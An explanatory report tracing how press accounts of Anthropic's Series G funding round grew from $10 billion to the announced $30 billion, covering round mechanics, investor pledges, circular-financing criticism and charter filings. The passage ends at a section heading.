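# How Anthropic's Series G grew from $10 billion to $30 billion, January–February 2026

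## What was the Series G, and how does a private funding round work?

The Series G was a funding round in which Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, raised money from private investors in early 2026. Press reports on 7 January, including Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026), put the round at $10 billion, based on unnamed people familiar with the talks. Those people expected GIC (Singapore's sovereign wealth fund) and Coatue Management (an American investment firm) to lead the round. On 12 February, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, with GIC and Coatue in the lead.

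Start-ups usually label successive private rounds by letter, and the letter also names the class of preferred shares investors buy. Preferred shares come with rights that ordinary shares lack, typically including first claim on the proceeds of a sale or liquidation.

Anthropic was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees and sells Claude largely to businesses and software developers. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and a stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before offering shares to the public, gives that purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Like other start-ups, Anthropic raises money by selling new shares.

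The sums are large because computing is expensive. Companies like Anthropic train and run their models on specialised chips in data centres, and they have to reserve computing capacity well before it brings in revenue. Outlook Business' *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $10 Bn at About $350 Bn Valuation*, which drew on a New York Times report, linked the money sought in January to a $50 billion expansion of data centres and to purchases of chips. The Decoder's *Claude creator Anthropic reportedly hits $350 billion valuation* reported that the company did not expect at the time to break even until 2028.

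That forecast was soon out of date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. He also found that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised by the autumn, and roughly $800 billion of commitments to buy computing. These figures postdate the Series G and include later fundraising, but they suggest that investors' money has served more to back contracts several times its size than to cover losses.

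### From a price to a close

A late-stage private round starts with the company negotiating a price with one or two lead investors, who are willing to put in large amounts. The price they agree on generally applies to all the other investors.

"Price" here means the price per share, although press reports nearly always express it as a valuation of the whole company. The pre-money valuation is the value the parties give the company before the new investment. Dividing it by the number of existing shares gives the price of one share. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the money raised in the round. O'Reilly's *Sample Term Sheet*, a template from the handbook *Venture Deals*, has blanks for the share price and both valuations. It counts shares on a "fully diluted" basis, meaning as if holders had converted all preferred shares into ordinary ones and exercised all options.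 The counting method matters to both sides because, at the same valuation, a higher count lowers the price of each new share.

Once the company and the lead investors agree, they sign a term sheet, which outlines the price and main terms before the binding contracts are signed. Cohen, Novak and McGillin's *Evolving Market Terms for Venture Capital Investments* says a term sheet usually includes the type of security, the price per share and corresponding pre-money valuation, and the investors' rights over control, dividends and liquidation. It is less clear how far a signed term sheet binds the parties. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the American trade body for venture investors, publishes a model term sheet with a footnote citing conflicting court rulings. In one of them, from 1935, a Massachusetts court called an agreement to reach an agreement "a contradiction in terms".

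Between the term sheet and the final contracts, the company decides which other investors may buy shares and how many each gets. If investors ask for more shares than the company planned to sell, it can cut their allotments or enlarge the round.

Investors make a binding promise to buy shares by signing a stock purchase agreement. The law firm Nixon Peabody describes this as the central document of a venture financing, which sets out the number of shares, their price and the date of the closing or closings. Under the model agreement from NVCA (2024), the company first files an amended charter with Delaware, and each purchaser then buys a set number of the new shares. Nixon Peabody explains that a company can also issue preferred shares in exchange for cancelling a debt or converting other securities, instead of for cash, so the announced size of a round may exceed the new cash the company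 receives.

The close, or closing, is the date when the company issues the shares and the investors pay for them. A round may have one close or several. If it has several, different groups of investors get their shares on different dates, and the final close can be weeks or months after the first.

On 7 January the Series G was apparently between the term sheet and the close. *Anthropic Signs Term Sheet for $10 Billion Raise*, a digest by the aggregator Particle.news and so a weak source, cites CNBC as reporting that the parties had signed a term sheet. *Anthropic plans new fundraise at $350 billion valuation, sources say* (Hu and Sophia, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that the round could close within weeks but that its size and terms could still change. One of Bloomberg's sources also said the total could change, so the reported $10 billion was a provisional figure for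 an unfinished deal.

The $30 billion figure is different because it came from Anthropic itself, for a round the company presented as done. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) described a completed deal to raise the money, which is not quite the same as having received it. Anthropic's announcement gives no closing dates, so it does not show whether the round had one close or several.

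### Why the size can change after the price

Suppose a company has 3.5 billion shares and a pre-money valuation of $350 billion, so each share costs $100. (The valuation is Anthropic's, but the share count is invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) If investors put in $10 billion, they receive 100 million new shares, and the company then has 3.6 billion shares, worth $360 billion in total. If they put in $30 billion, they receive 300 million new shares, and the company has 3.8 billion shares, worth $380 billion. The larger round leaves existing holders with a smaller percentage of the company, an effect called dilution, but the share price is the same, so no one has to renegotiate the pre-money valuation.

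Standard contracts let a company keep selling shares after a round's initial closing. The NVCA's model purchase agreement allows these additional sales "on the same terms and conditions", up to a maximum number of shares set by the company and its investors. Before anyone signs the agreement, the company has more freedom because it can add buyers.

A round that grows in this way differs from a "tranched" one, in which investors promise the full amount at the outset but pay it in stages. Troutman's *Modeling the Market*, a law firm's note on the model documents, distinguishes successive sales on the same terms from investments that arrive over time or when the company reaches a milestone. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* gives the example of a $10 million round in which the investor pays $5 million at the initial closing and the other $5 million only if the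 company reaches a target, such as $10 million of annual recurring revenue. Staged payment doesn't change the planned total, whereas the reported total of the Series G tripled, and Anthropic mentioned no milestones when it announced the result. Anthropic also said that the round included a portion of the investments that Microsoft and Nvidia had already announced, so some of the increase may not have been new money.

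Anthropic called its $380 billion February valuation "post-money", so subtracting the $30 billion raised gives a pre-money valuation of $350 billion, the same figure reported in January. This match also clarifies the first reports. Hu and Sophia wrote that the fundraising would value the company at $350 billion, but didn't specify whether this included the new money. Bloomberg wrote that it did not, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly seeking to raise $10B at $350B valuation* (2026) also called the figure pre-money. If the $350 billion had included $10 billion of new investment, the pre-money valuation would have been $340 billion, and a $30 billion round at the same price would have produced a post-money valuation of $370 billion.

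Confusing a company's valuation before a funding round with its valuation afterward can make it seem to have gained value when it has only gained cash. In January, The Decoder reported that Anthropic's valuation had nearly doubled since the previous September, when it was $183 billion. In February, DealStreetAsia's *Anthropic clinches $380b valuation after $30b funding round*, a Reuters story, reported that it had more than doubled. Both are right, since $350 billion is 1.9 times $183 billion and $380 billion is 2.1 times. Investors had not raised their estimate of the business in between, so the higher ratio comes entirely from adding the $30 billion in new cash.

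### Anthropic's position at the end of 2025

The $183 billion valuation comes from the previous round, the Series F. In early September 2025 Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at that post-money valuation, which implies a pre-money valuation of $170 billion. The investment firm ICONIQ led the round, with Fidelity Management & Research Company and Lightspeed Venture Partners as co-leads. Coatue and GIC, the two leads of the Series G, also invested in the Series F, so they already held shares when they negotiated the Series G price.

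Anthropic's valuation had been rising fast before the Series G. The company raised $3.5 billion at a $61.5 billion valuation in its Series E in March 2025, then $13 billion at $183 billion in its Series F later that year. Tech.eu's *Anthropic raises $13 billion at $183 billion valuation* (2025) said the valuation had more than tripled between the two rounds, though it was just under three times as high. The $10 billion reported in January 2026 would have made the Series G smaller than the Series F, at about twice the valuation.

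Revenue expectations had also risen. According to SiliconANGLE, Reuters had reported in October that Anthropic was on track to end 2025 with annual recurring revenue of $9 billion. Free Malaysia Today's *Anthropic plans an IPO as early as 2026* (2025), a longer version of a Reuters story, reported that the company projected a run rate of up to about $26 billion for 2026 and had more than 300,000 business customers. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, whatever it earned in the previous eleven months. For a business growing this quickly, the run rate can be far above the revenue of any actual year.

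The Financial Times reported the first signs of another raise on 2 December 2025, three months after the Series F. According to Reuters' summary, *Anthropic plans an IPO as early as 2026, FT reports* (2025), Anthropic was negotiating a private round that could value it at more than $300 billion. It had also hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to prepare for an initial public offering, a first sale of shares to the general public, which could come as early as 2026. Talks with investment banks were early and informal. A company spokesperson told the newspaper that Anthropic had not decided when or whether to go public, and that companies of its size commonly operate as if they were already listed.

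In *Anthropic considers IPO preparations as AI rivalry intensifies*, Hajdari (2025) described hiring the lawyers as a shift for a company that had until recently run more like a research laboratory. She added that any listing would test how far investors would back businesses whose growth depends on so much capital and computing.

Private shares are hard to sell, and buyers may wait years for a chance to get out, so the prospect of a listing within a year or so matters to investors in a private round. In December 2025 unnamed sources had reported that Anthropic might list, and the company left the possibility open. The report proved accurate. Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, with Wilson Sonsini's lawyers named on the cover. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced its offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, nearly all of them new shares sold by the company.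 CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the total at $81.3 billion, the largest sum any company had raised by going public.

The December report was roughly right about the valuation in the private round. Reuters' account of it does not include the amount Anthropic wanted to raise. The Wall Street Journal reported that amount as $10 billion five weeks later, on 7 January.

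## How did the reported size change between 7 January and 12 February?

The Wall Street Journal first reported the round on 7 January, and Reuters, Bloomberg and CNBC followed the same day. They all gave the size as $10 billion, but more sources supported the valuation than the size. Hu and Sophia, reporting for Reuters, had two sources of their own for the valuation and for a "multi-billion-dollar" fundraise, but took the $10 billion figure from the Journal. Bloomberg cited several people on the valuation and the lead investors, but only one on the size. The New York Times also had sources who described talks about roughly $10 billion, according to eWEEK's *Anthropic Eyes $10B Funding Round at $350B Valuation* (2026).

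The $10 billion was a target. None of these outlets reported that investors had promised the money, and the Times, the Journal and Bloomberg all cautioned that the deal could still change. The target also excluded the up to $5 billion that Microsoft had pledged in November 2025 and the up to $10 billion that Nvidia had pledged. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Double Valuation in New Funding Round* described the new round as separate from that partnership.

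### When did the parties sign the term sheet?

CNBC also reported that Anthropic had signed a term sheet. Its report is available here mainly through digests, which disagree about which outlet reported the signing. The Gentle Light's *Anthropic signs term sheet for $10 billion at $350 billion valuation* attributes the news of the signing to CNBC and the first report of the round to the Journal. Particle.news also names CNBC as the source for the signing, but Fintech News names the Journal. CNBC is the more likely source, because Reuters, Bloomberg and SiliconANGLE all drew on the Journal's story or covered the same news that day, and none of them mentioned a signing.

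Bloomberg could describe Anthropic as "in talks" even with a term sheet signed, because the company still had to settle the other investors' shares of the round.

None of these accounts gives the date of the signing. If CNBC was right, it was no later than 7 January. When the Financial Times reported on the talks at the start of December, its sources spoke only of a valuation that could exceed $300 billion, which suggests that the parties had not yet settled on $350 billion. A signing later in December or in the first week of January would fit both reports.

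### 18 January: $25 billion or more

Eleven days after the first reports, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic aimed to raise $25 billion or more, at least two and a half times the $10 billion first reported, at the same $350 billion valuation. It cited sources whom Tech Monitor described as having direct knowledge of the discussions. Palyekar (2026), in *Sequoia to join GIC, Coatue in Anthropic investment, FT reports*, wrote that Reuters could not immediately verify the story and that neither Anthropic nor the investors had responded.

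This was again a target, but GIC and Coatue had each committed $1.5 billion, according to Tech Monitor's summary. PYMNTS's *Sequoia Wants In on Anthropic's $25 Billion Funding Round* lists up to $15 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft and another $10 billion from venture capitalists and other investors. The $3 billion from the two leads is presumably included in that $10 billion, since the total would otherwise be $28 billion.

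In this breakdown, most of the increase since 7 January was money from Microsoft and Nvidia that earlier reports had counted separately. The breakdown also fits poorly with PYMNTS's phrase "at least $25 billion". Microsoft and Nvidia had pledged at most $15 billion, so the round would reach $25 billion only if both invested the maximum or if other investors supplied more than $10 billion.

The Financial Times's sources expected the round to close within a few weeks. Anthropic was still choosing which investors to admit, and the final total could change.

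Around 21 January Bloomberg reported for the first time that investors had committed as much as Anthropic had sought. PE Insights' *Investors pile into Anthropic as revenues top $9bn run rate* relays Bloomberg's figure of more than $10 billion in new commitments, which Bloomberg counted alongside the $15 billion from earlier. Coatue and GIC were again reported to be investing about $1.5 billion each, and the investment firm Iconiq $1 billion or more, for a total of roughly $4 billion. On this account, Anthropic had reached its original target within about two weeks of the first press reports.

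### 27 January: a close and a raise still under way

On Tuesday 27 January, CNBC and the Financial Times published accounts that seem to contradict each other. CNBC's *Anthropic closes latest funding round above $10 billion and could go higher* reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the round had closed with between $10 billion and $15 billion. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic was set to raise about $20 billion, double its initial target, and would need some more weeks to finish.

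The two accounts are consistent if CNBC was describing the first close. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Set to Raise About $20B in Fundraising Deal* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic would lock in an initial $10 billion to $15 billion "as early as Tuesday" and complete the raise in the coming weeks. CNBC reported the same range on the same day. eWEEK's *Anthropic Poised for $20B Funding Round* (2026), also summarising the Financial Times, calls the $10 billion to $15 billion an "initial close". CNBC's sources apparently treated the first investors' commitments as the close of the round, while the Financial Times's sources counted them as a stage in a larger one.

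Even with this explanation, the two reports differ on the source of any further money. CNBC's sources said the total could still grow if Microsoft and Nvidia contributed, though CNBC said it was unclear whether they would. The Financial Times reported that the remaining money would come from venture capitalists and other investors. Both could have been true, but CNBC didn't suggest that financial investors were still joining.

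Later reporting supports the Financial Times. A week afterwards, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) referred to the company's "ongoing fundraising", and on 10 February a large new financial investor was still negotiating to join. Anyone who took CNBC's headline to mean that the round was over would have underestimated its final size by at least $15 billion.

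It is unclear whether investors received any shares on 27 January. CNBC's sources said a close had already happened, the Financial Times's sources said one might happen that day, and Bloomberg wrote on 6 February that the deal had "not yet officially closed". Bloomberg may have meant the final close, or the first investors may have committed in January without yet completing the purchase. Share records are better evidence on that question than anonymous accounts.

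The Financial Times's figure had meanwhile dropped from at least $25 billion to about $20 billion, probably because the paper was counting Microsoft's and Nvidia's money differently. Nothing else in its coverage suggests that the round was shrinking. It described the $20 billion as twice the original goal and reported that demand had exceeded expectations.

### February: "more than $20 billion", then $30 billion

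The reported size barely changed over the next two weeks. Bloomberg's article on the tender offer, published early on 4 February (GMT), cited one person familiar with the matter and said the round could be "more than $20 billion". A tender offer is an organised sale in which existing holders, here employees, sell their shares. The proceeds go to them instead of the company, so the tender offer ran alongside the Series G without adding to its size. The same person confirmed that both deals used the $350 billion valuation and that it was pre-money.

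Bloomberg's report on Friday 6 February, *Anthropic's more than $20 billion funding to close*, was more definite. People familiar with the matter said that Anthropic was settling the final details of a round that was "likely" to raise more than $20 billion and could close as soon as the following week. They said that Anthropic had first sought $10 billion, and they attributed part of the increase to excess interest from investors. Timing and specific terms could still change. Reuters again repeated the story, in *Anthropic's more than $20 billion funding to close* (Dey, 2026), but said that it could not immediately verify the account and that Anthropic had not immediately responded.

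Bloomberg lists cheques of more than $1 billion each from Coatue, GIC and Iconiq "in addition to" as much as $15 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft. It does not say whether the "more than $20 billion" includes that $15 billion, which is the most important omission for working out the total.

The last report before the announcement came on 10 February. According to Bloomberg Law's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026), the Abu Dhabi investor MGX was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in a round set to raise more than $20 billion. The article's sources expected an announcement about MGX within days but said no decision was final.

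On 12 February Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. The company had made no earlier public statement about the round and had declined to comment to reporters on 7 January, 27 January and 6 February, so this was the first figure with a named source. Bloomberg and Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* both reported the $30 billion from the company's statement, so they don't independently confirm it. Anthropic did not mention its original target or explain how the round had grown.

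The table sets out the sequence. The fourth column matters as much as the third, because the outlets were often measuring different things.

| Date | Outlet | Size | What the figure meant | Sourcing | What could still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Wall Street Journal | $10 billion | Target | Unnamed people | Size and terms |
| 7 January | CNBC, via The Gentle Light | $10 billion | Sum in a signed term sheet | Unnamed people | Binding contracts had yet to follow |
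| 7 January | Bloomberg | $10 billion | Sum under discussion | One unnamed person for the size | Total |
| 18 January | Financial Times, via Tech Monitor and PYMNTS | $25 billion or more | Target, with up to $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia | Unnamed people with direct knowledge | Total and choice of investors |
| About 21 January | Bloomberg, via PE Insights | More than $10 billion | New commitments | Unnamed people | – |
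| 27 January | CNBC | $10 billion to $15 billion | Close, apparently the first | Three unnamed people | Total, if Microsoft and Nvidia joined |
| 27 January | Financial Times, via eWEEK | About $20 billion | Expected total | Unnamed people | $5 billion to $10 billion still to come |
| 4 February | Bloomberg Law | More than $20 billion | Possible total | One unnamed person | Fundraising still under way |
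| 6 February | Bloomberg | More than $20 billion | Likely total | Unnamed people | Timing and terms |
| 10 February | Bloomberg Law | More than $20 billion | Expected total | Unnamed people | MGX's investment not final |
| 12 February | Anthropic | $30 billion | Sum raised, with part of Microsoft's and Nvidia's money | Company statement | – |

### How accurate were the reports?

Every outlet that named lead investors on 7 January named GIC and Coatue, and Anthropic named the same two on 12 February. Most of the other investors reporters expected to join are also on Anthropic's list.

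The pre-money valuation was still the $350 billion that Bloomberg had reported on the first day. Reuters had called this nearly double the previous valuation, and the Financial Times called it more than double only because it compared it with the Series F's pre-money valuation of $170 billion.

The sources predicted the timing well, though most of them left some room for error. The Journal's "within weeks" was 36 days. Bloomberg's sources said on 6 February that the round could close as soon as the next week, which was correct if the announcement marks the close. The exception is CNBC's report of 27 January, which was wrong only if its sources meant the final close.

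None of the reports published before 12 February gave the round's full size of $30 billion. The Financial Times gave the highest figure, $25 billion or more, and two days before the announcement Bloomberg was still reporting more than $20 billion. Neither outlet was wrong, because both figures were minimums, but few readers would take "more than $20 billion" to mean $30 billion.

Later reports from Bloomberg and the Financial Times confirm that Anthropic first sought the $10 billion reported on 7 January. The reporters who gave that figure also said it might change, so it would be unfair to call it a mistake. The February figure is harder to excuse, because sources were by then describing a deal in its last days. It was nearly $10 billion below the final $30 billion, and MGX's hundreds of millions of dollars could not have closed that gap.

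Bloomberg's sources may have been counting only some of the investors. This seems the most likely explanation, because the outlets had already disagreed in January about whether Microsoft and Nvidia belonged in the total, and Anthropic's $30 billion included part of their money. Alternatively, the sources may have been using an old or cautious number. Other investors may also have committed very large sums at the last moment, but it is hard to see how a company could arrange that much in two days without anyone close to the deal expecting it on 10 February.

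The number of articles also overstates how much evidence there was. Five newsrooms did the original reporting on the size: the Journal, Bloomberg, CNBC, the New York Times and the Financial Times. Nearly everything else was summary, which can repeat errors. On 6 February, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's run-rate revenue had passed $9 billion "last summer". In January, it had dated that milestone to the end of 2025 and put the summer figure at roughly $4 billion, and Anthropic had announced just over $5 billion for August. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Days Away From Concluding $20 Billion Funding Round* then repeated the wrong date.

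The reported size of Anthropic's previous round also grew. Bloomberg first reported that the company was seeking up to $5 billion at a $170 billion valuation. By 21 August 2025 this had risen to as much as $10 billion, which Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise Up to $10 Billion in New Funding* (2025) attributed to strong investor demand. Twelve days later, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Completes New Funding Round at $183 Billion Value* (2025) reported a final size of $13 billion, which it described as larger than expected. As with Series G, the final size exceeded the last reported figure, while the pre-money valuation stayed at $170 billion throughout.

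Elon Musk's xAI had also exceeded its original target in early January 2026, raising $20 billion instead of $15 billion, as Tech Monitor noted. Three rounds are too few to establish a rule, and all of them took place when investors were unusually eager to fund AI companies. Still, a reader who remembered the Series F had good reason in January to treat $10 billion as a starting point. The Series F would have been a poor guide to the final size, though. Its total was 2.6 times the first reported figure, and the same multiple would have put the Series G at $26 billion rather than $30 billion.

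## How much of the increase came from counting Microsoft's and Nvidia's money?

Microsoft's and Nvidia's money probably accounts for about half of the increase. The reported size of the round rose by $20 billion between 7 January and 12 February, and roughly $10 billion of that seems to be money the two companies had pledged in November 2025, which the first reports left out. Anthropic gave no figure for their part, so this estimate depends on comparing press reports that counted different things. Microsoft and Nvidia had pledged at most $15 billion, so at least $5 billion of the increase came from other investors.

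### The November 2025 agreement

On 18 November 2025 the three companies announced several linked deals. In their joint statement, which Microsoft published on its blog, Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where Claude would run on Nvidia's hardware. It also agreed to contract for additional capacity of up to one gigawatt. (The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw.)

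The statement separately mentions an initial commitment of up to one gigawatt of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) treated this as a second purchase of similar size, but the companies may have been describing the same capacity twice, since the Azure data centres would use Nvidia's systems anyway. Under the rest of the agreement, Nvidia and Anthropic would adapt their chips and models to each other, and Microsoft would offer Claude to its cloud customers and keep it in its Copilot assistants.

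The words "up to" in the statement set a ceiling on each investor's contribution, and the statement gives no minimum, share price or timetable. Nvidia added in its next quarterly report that its agreement was "subject to certain closing conditions" (quoted in the financial newsletter issue *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic therefore began 2026 with a promise of as much as $15 billion, which could arrive in the Series G, in a later round, or not in full.

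### The four figures on one basis

The $10 billion in the first reports left out the $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia had promised, and the Financial Times's $25 billion included it. The first jump in the reported size could therefore have happened without any new demand for Anthropic's shares.

The next figure, about $20 billion, was more likely a rise of $10 billion than the $5 billion cut it appears to be, because it seems to cover only financial investors (venture firms, hedge funds, asset managers and sovereign wealth funds). The Financial Times compared it with the original target, which had excluded Microsoft and Nvidia, and expected the rest of the money to come from venture capitalists and other investors.

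The $20 billion also seems too small to have included the full $15 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia. If it had, financial investors would have been supplying only $5 billion, but Bloomberg had reported the week before that they had made more than $10 billion of new commitments. The total could still have included a smaller contribution from the two companies, perhaps $5 billion, but then the Financial Times would have been wrong about where the remaining money was to come from.

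| Date | Reported size | Microsoft and Nvidia | Other investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | $10 billion | Excluded | $10 billion |
| 18 January | $25 billion or more | Up to $15 billion included | About $10 billion |
| 27 January | About $20 billion | Apparently excluded | About $20 billion |
| 12 February | $30 billion | "A portion" included | $15 billion to $30 billion |

In the last column, the target for other investors stays flat for the first eleven days and then doubles by 27 January. The headline figures are therefore misleading about when the larger increase happened.

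### How large was the portion?

Anthropic included "a portion" of the two pledges in the Series G. Call that portion P. Other investors then supplied $30 billion minus P.

Microsoft and Nvidia supplied some of the $30 billion, since the announcement includes both companies, but no more than $15 billion unless they exceeded their pledges. Other investors therefore supplied between $15 billion and $30 billion. If the two companies put in the full $15 billion, their money accounts for three-quarters of the $20 billion increase, and other investors still supplied one and a half times the original $10 billion target. If the two companies put in very little, their money accounts for almost none of the increase, and other investors supplied nearly three times the target.

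Only press reports can narrow this range. If financial investors supplied the $20 billion reported in late January, P is $10 billion. Counting Microsoft's and Nvidia's money would then account for half of the $20 billion increase, and new money for the other half. Nvidia would also have supplied at least $5 billion, because Microsoft's pledge could cover at most $5 billion of P.

The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. By February, Bloomberg's sources said "more than $20 billion", and each additional $1 billion from financial investors lowers P by $1 billion. If they supplied $23 billion, P would be $7 billion, and counting it would explain about a third of the increase. P could be well above $10 billion only if financial investors supplied less than the Financial Times expected, even though every report at the time described strong demand.

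If the round included about $10 billion from Microsoft and Nvidia, that would also explain why the total wasn't higher. Their full $15 billion plus $20 billion from other investors would have made a $35 billion round. Anthropic announced $30 billion and said the round included only part of the money from Microsoft and Nvidia.

TechCrunch stated that most of the money came from Microsoft and Nvidia. For that to be true of the $30 billion round Anthropic announced, the two companies would have had to invest more than the $15 billion they had pledged, and "a portion" suggests they invested less. The statement would fit a round of $20 billion or $25 billion that included the full $15 billion, so it may reflect one of the earlier totals.

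Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists $15.16 billion for one class of Series G shares and names Microsoft and Nvidia among the buyers of that class. The remaining $14.84 billion of the $30 billion therefore cannot simply be their money, even though it is very close to the $15 billion pledge.

### Traces in Microsoft's and Nvidia's accounts

A payment of several billion dollars should show up in the quarterly accounts that companies listed in the United States publish. The clearest evidence in Microsoft's accounts is a gain. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reported that the company's results for April to June 2026 included $3.2 billion from its stake in Anthropic, so Microsoft owned a stake by the end of June. It is harder to work out what Microsoft paid, because a gain measures only the change in value. A $3.2 billion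 stake that doubled would produce this gain, and so would a $1.6 billion stake that tripled. Microsoft could also have recorded part of the increase in a different quarter.

Nvidia's accounts give totals that are too broad to help much. Its financial year ended on 25 January 2026, two days before the apparent first close of the Series G, so unless Nvidia paid early, its payment should appear in the next quarter's accounts, which run to 26 April. Nvidia invested $18.6 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds that quarter, some of it in "AI model makers". That is nearly twice its full pledge to Anthropic, so it fits any value of P. Nvidia also had $27 billion of investment commitments outstanding at the end of April, which could include any part of the pledge it had not yet paid.

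*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings for 2026 and found that Nvidia's did not name Anthropic. The only Nvidia filing that did was the quarterly report from November 2025. When Nvidia published its results in February 2026, it listed the Anthropic investment among the quarter's highlights, but described it only as announced and gave no amount.

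A later purchase by Nvidia makes the estimate less certain. In November 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's initial public offering, and Microsoft agreed to buy $1 billion. Cape Fear Advisors connected the $10 billion purchase with Nvidia's 2025 agreement to invest "up to $10 billion", but said that this was its own inference. If the whole purchase fulfilled that agreement, Nvidia would have invested nothing under it in February. Microsoft and Nvidia together would then have supplied no more than Microsoft's $5 billion of the round, and other investors would have supplied at least $25 billion.

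This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the Series G included money from both companies. A single $10 billion ceiling can't cover a contribution in February and another full $10 billion in November, so at least part of the later purchase was probably a new commitment. The prospectus gives this reading some support. According to Cape Fear Advisors, it links Google's purchase in the same share sale to an option under an earlier agreement and the chipmaker AMD's purchase to a supply contract, but the newsletter had to infer the link between Nvidia's purchase and its earlier commitment.

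### Were suppliers financing their own customer?

Critics call investments like these circular financing. Nvidia buys shares in Anthropic. Anthropic spends the cash on Azure, and Microsoft uses some of what it receives to buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia then reports sales that its own money helped to pay for. If many of a supplier's customers depend on its money in this way, its sales overstate the demand from customers spending their own money. The supplier would also lose both its investment and the sales if a customer failed.

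Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reported that Nvidia had drawn this criticism for investing in customers such as OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. The Anthropic agreement is similar. The $70 billion in the headline probably overstates how much Nvidia invested in customers, because it includes $40.6 billion of marketable securities. That category normally covers bonds as well as shares, and Nvidia held only $17.7 billion of listed companies' shares at the end of that financial year. A better measure is the $17.5 billion it spent on private investments, up from $1.5 billion a year earlier.

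In *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report, Nvidia acknowledges that the private companies it funds include AI developers that buy its products directly or through cloud providers. It warns that the companies it funds may never become profitable and that it may not earn a return. In the following quarterly report, Nvidia says it invests to improve its growth opportunities, develop the network of companies around its products and strengthen its competitive position.

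The last of these reasons makes particular sense for Anthropic, which also trains and runs Claude on chips designed by Amazon and Google, so Nvidia had a customer to win from its rivals. According to a New York Times report summarised in Chinese by 凤凰网's *Anthropic冲刺万亿估值IPO，英伟达拟投百亿美元与芯片巨头深度绑定* (2026), Nvidia and Anthropic had done little business together before the November 2025 agreement, and their chief executives had publicly attacked each other's positions on AI regulation. This helps explain why Nvidia wanted the deal, but it also gives the critics some support, because the investment and the new business came at the same time.

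The better reply to the objection is that Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Azure, twice the most that Microsoft and Nvidia had together agreed to invest. Even if Anthropic had spent all their money there, it would have needed at least $15 billion more from its customers or other investors. The gap is much wider for Microsoft alone. By November 2026 Anthropic owed Microsoft at least $47.2 billion for the period to June 2033, according to Cape Fear Advisors, while Microsoft had agreed to invest no more than $6 billion across the 2025 pledge and the public offering.

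Neither supplier also needed Anthropic to make its sales look healthy. Nvidia's maximum investment of $10 billion was less than 5% of its $215.9 billion revenue in the year to January 2026. Microsoft had $627 billion of commercial revenue under contract but not yet recognised at the end of March, and Anthropic's $30 billion commitment would be about 5% of that.

Anthropic could also use revenue from its growing business to pay its bills. It reported run-rate revenue of $14 billion when it announced the Series G, but that was less than half of the Azure commitment, and it had other suppliers to pay.

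These figures show that Anthropic did not pay for its purchases only with its suppliers' money. They are weaker evidence that the $30 billion reflects investors' confidence. A pension fund or venture firm that buys Anthropic's shares makes money only if the shares do well. Microsoft and Nvidia could also profit from what Anthropic bought, so they had a reason to invest even at a price that a purely financial investor might have refused.

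## What do corporate filings show about the shares sold?

Anthropic appears to have sold its Series G shares at $259.14 each, a price that Amazon's accounts support. By 26 January, Anthropic's charter seems to have allowed it to sell $23.5 billion of shares at that price, more than double the $10 billion reported less than three weeks earlier. The number of shares investors bought is less certain, because a charter only limits how many a company may sell.

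### Authorised and issued shares

A Delaware company files its charter, called a certificate of incorporation, with the state. NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, a model for companies with venture investors, explains that the document "establishes the powers, preferences and special rights" of each class of stock. It also sets the number of authorised shares, the maximum of each class that the company can issue. Anthropic therefore had to amend its certificate before it could sell any Series G shares. These filings are public, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on the company's certificate and its past versions, obtained from Delaware.

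Multiplying a class's authorised shares by their price gives the most the company could raise from it. The company receives money only for the shares it issues, so the actual amount can be much lower. The *Anthropic Report* (2024), from the private-company data vendor Notice.co, counted every authorised Series D share as outstanding and so put that round at $5.5 billion. One class, the D-3, accounted for $3.4 billion, with 114 million authorised shares. Forge Global now lists only 5 million D-3 shares, worth $150 million, and $1.3 billion for the three Series D classes together. The lower figures probably come from a later charter, since companies amending their charters often reduce an old class's authorised shares to the number issued.

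### The January charter

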